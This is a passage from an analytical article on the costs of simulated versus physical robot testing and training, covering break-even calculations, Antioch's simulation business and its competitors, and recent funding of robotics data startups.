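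The break-even point depends mostly on the set-up cost and the price of a physical trial. At the estimated $2 per trial for a tabletop arm, simulation breaks even only after about 105,000 trials, so most small teams would do better to keep testing on the real arm. If a trial costs $5,000 to stage, simulation breaks even after 40. In the article that Hernández Dalas reposted, Mellsop gives the example of testing a robot's safety procedures in a burning warehouse, which hardly anyone could afford to stage even once.

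The set-up can also cost much less than $200,000. Jain and colleagues rebuilt a tabletop scene with about 20 minutes of human work. If building and checking a simple scene costs $2,000, simulation pays for itself after about 100 trials at $20 each. An operator who only wants to rank policies on rigid objects may save money quickly, but one who needs to simulate cardboard flaps accurately may never save any.

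### New tasks and misleading trials

A warehouse changes its products, and some of the simulator has to change with them. Suppose $150,000 of the set-up goes on the arm, cameras and software, which the engineer can reuse, and $50,000 goes on the items and packing station, which she has to model again for each task. The number of trials needed per task is then

(150,000 / *T* + 50,000) / 19.90

where *T* is the number of tasks.

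| Number of tasks | Trials needed per task if she reuses the arm's model | Trials needed per task if she rebuilds everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| 5 | 4,020 | 10,050 |
| 20 | 2,889 | 10,050 |

Even with hundreds of tasks, she needs more than 2,500 trials of each to recover the $50,000. So the price of modelling one more product matters more to a warehouse than the price of the first simulation.

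Wasted trials add little to the cost if the engineer can tell which ones are useful. If nine out of ten simulated trials only repeat what she already knows, each useful one costs $1 and the break-even point rises from 10,050 to 10,526. The saving disappears only when 199 out of 200 trials are useless.

The more serious problem is that simulated trials can be wrong, so the engineer still has to run some physical ones. Luo and colleagues describe a method that combines the two. How much it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same trial. The table gives the break-even point for the cheapest mix, measured in the number of physical trials she would have needed without simulation to get an equally precise estimate.

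| ρ | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050 trials |
| 0.8 | 17,600 trials |
| 0.6 | 34,400 trials |
| 0.3 | 204,000 trials |
| 0 | Never |

At a correlation of 0.3, the engineer would still need at least 91% of her physical trials, even if computing were free. In that case, paying more for a better simulator is worthwhile only if it raises the correlation substantially.

For training on the conveyor task, Liu and colleagues' simulated demonstrations replaced about 900 real ones. Robotics Center puts the labour for 500 usable demonstrations at $800 to $1,200, so 900 would cost roughly $1,400 to $2,200. That would pay for about three days of a senior engineer's time, which is hardly enough to build and calibrate a simulator. Using a simulator to replace demonstrations of one easy task is therefore likely to lose money, unless it also covers lighting and objects that would be expensive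 to arrange in reality.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case for simulation. A million attempts would cost $2 million on real arms, at $2 each, compared with $100,000 in simulation, at ten cents each, plus the cost of setting up the simulation.

### Figure's budget and Antioch's customers

On 3 September 2026, Figure announced a deal with the British computing provider Nscale for up to 100,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin processors. According to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*, Figure initially committed $3.5 billion and intends to raise that to more than $6 billion. The initial commitment is more than a hundred times Antioch's September round and would pay for 17,500 simulators at $200,000 each.

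The commitment covers a contract of several years, though, and Figure doesn't expect the first chips, in Barstow, Texas, until the second half of 2027. The companies haven't disclosed how many chips will arrive first. Nscale will also become a shareholder in Figure, so the value of its stake will depend partly on whether the robots sell.

Spending more doesn't always buy better data. The Rundown AI cites a study by Fanqi Lin and colleagues that used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. Performance improved as the researchers added new places and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually helped little. For a small company, this is a reason to record a few demonstrations in each of many places, which adds travel time but not recording time.

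Robotics companies already spend more than $100 million a year on real-world data from collection firms, according to Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, cited in PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. Nikita Rudin of Flexion, which trains humanoids in simulation, writes in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (2026) that most of the billions recently raised for humanoids pays for people to operate robots. Their companies sell competing products, so each man has a commercial interest in his claim.

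Many of Antioch's customers can afford to spend like this, although Mellsop presents it as the choice for companies that cannot. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that they include Fortune 500 companies and engineering teams at the largest technology firms. Amazon could certainly pay for its own simulator, yet its subsidiary Ring uses Antioch's. This suggests that buying a simulator can make sense even for a rich company, but it is little evidence that a small robot maker can afford Antioch's.

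### Antioch's savings and its business case

Nebius, which sells Antioch its computing, says that compared with Antioch's previous cloud provider, total cost of ownership fell by 23%, simulation cycles ran up to 50% faster, and the number of parallel simulations rose by 40%. Nebius also says its rates allow Antioch to charge customers less.

These figures don't measure what a customer saves by replacing physical tests. If the whole 23% saving reached the customer, a ten-cent trial would cost 7.7 cents and the break-even point would fall from 10,050 trials to 10,039. Faster results were worth more to the robot maker that got them in hours instead of weeks, because its engineers could try more ideas in a month. Nebius doesn't estimate the value of that speed or the cost of building the customer's simulation.

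Antioch's business case depends on sharing this work across customers. If a good radar model costs $1 million to develop, twenty customers could cover it for $50,000 each. According to Claw Times, Antioch also argues that working with many customers lets it improve its simulations more than any single company could alone. For that to work, customers have to let Antioch use their measurements to improve a product that their competitors may also buy.

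In the article that Hernández Dalas reposted, Mellsop says Antioch first copies a customer's existing physical tests one for one in simulation, then moves on to situations that nobody could stage. Because the customer has already paid for the physical tests, checking the simulation against reality costs little extra.

Growth may be harder. In April, Antioch had eight employees, and Mellsop said engineers who know both robot sensors and simulation software were among the hardest people to find. He said Antioch had developed simulations of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and that soft objects, fluids and dexterity would come next. Those last three matter most for the packing arm. As of early December 2026, Antioch appears not to have announced more funding or named any customers since its September round.

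### Who could replace Antioch

NVIDIA is Antioch's main supplier and its most obvious threat, because it could take much of Antioch's business by adding good calibration tools to Isaac Sim. For now the two are partners, and SiliconANGLE reports that an NVIDIA executive, Ian Andrews, invested in Antioch's September round. NVIDIA earns money when people run simulations on its chips, whoever sells the software, so it may leave Antioch to do the laborious work for individual customers.

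World Labs has moved closer to Antioch's business since SceniX joined it in July. It could now sell the whole process, from rebuilding a workspace in simulation to testing a policy there. The threat is more serious if Antioch's own forecast is right and fully learned simulators win, because a company with better learned models would have less need for Antioch's hand-programmed ones.

Large customers may also build their own simulators. Schlager told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that developing test platforms at Meta had required enormous investment, but AI agents could lower that cost. Antioch hopes to have agents do more of the building, and a customer's own agents could do the same work with Isaac Sim. If set-up costs fall for everyone, more companies will use simulation, but fewer will need to pay a specialist for it. Antioch's lasting advantage would then be its measurements of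 real sensors and motors, which an agent can't produce by writing code.

### Investors are backing both sides

Investors have put similar amounts into startups that use simulation and startups that record people.

| Company | Round | Main source of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Machenta | $40 million, October 2026 | Simulation |
| Sunrise Robotics | $40 million, December 2026 | Simulated copies of factory workstations |
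| Microagi | $55 million, July 2026 | Recordings of people at work |
| Maxinsights | $30 million, October 2026 | Recordings of people at work and at home |

Machenta had only 11 staff when it raised $40 million, according to *Machenta raises $40M to teach robots a task from a single demonstration* (Dina, 2026). If a robot really can learn a new task from one demonstration, adding a task costs almost nothing, which removes the main obstacle to breaking even.

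Sunrise has the most commercial experience of the simulation companies here. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Factory robots trained in virtual worlds win $40m backing* (2026) reports that Sunrise's two-armed robots have worked in customers' factories for 18 months, and that one installation can handle more than 1,000 parts a day. The robots mostly load circuit boards for testing and separate them from larger panels. Sunrise films the workstation and a person doing the job, builds a simulated copy from the footage, and trains the robot before delivering it. At the electronics manufacturer Asteelflash, a robot was running within hours of delivery, though a few months after Sunrise first collected data there.

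This shows that factories will pay for robots trained in simulation, at least to handle rigid parts of known shape. Sunrise's market also tests how serious the rebuilding problem is, since its customers make many products in small batches. Fortune (2025) reports that Sunrise mainly targets companies making fewer than 100,000 parts a year. If preparing the robot for a new product cost $20,000, it would add 20 cents to each part in a run of 100,000, but $4 in a run of 5,000. Sunrise says it deploys robots up to ten times faster than traditional methods, but a factory would also need to know what it would pay to prepare the robot for a second and third product.

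Microagi also starts by recording workers but skips the simulation. It uses cameras and sensor-equipped gloves, then adapts existing robot models to a specific job in a customer's factory (Stanciuc, 2026, *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*). It pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. A factory's choice between Microagi and Sunrise may depend on whether it costs less for engineers to simulate the job than for people to demonstrate it.

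Maxinsights sells recordings to companies that train models. Dina (2026) reports in *Maxinsights raises $30M to turn everyday chores into robot training data* that the company has captured more than 2 million hours, of which 1.5 million are ready for use, so a usable hour costs at least a third more than a recorded one. At Micro1's $15 an hour, 2 million hours would have cost $30 million, as much as Maxinsights raised in its new round. Maxinsights is also developing a glove that measures grip force and the weight of objects. These measurements would supply some of the touch data that ordinary video lacks, and engineers could also use them to calibrate a simulator.
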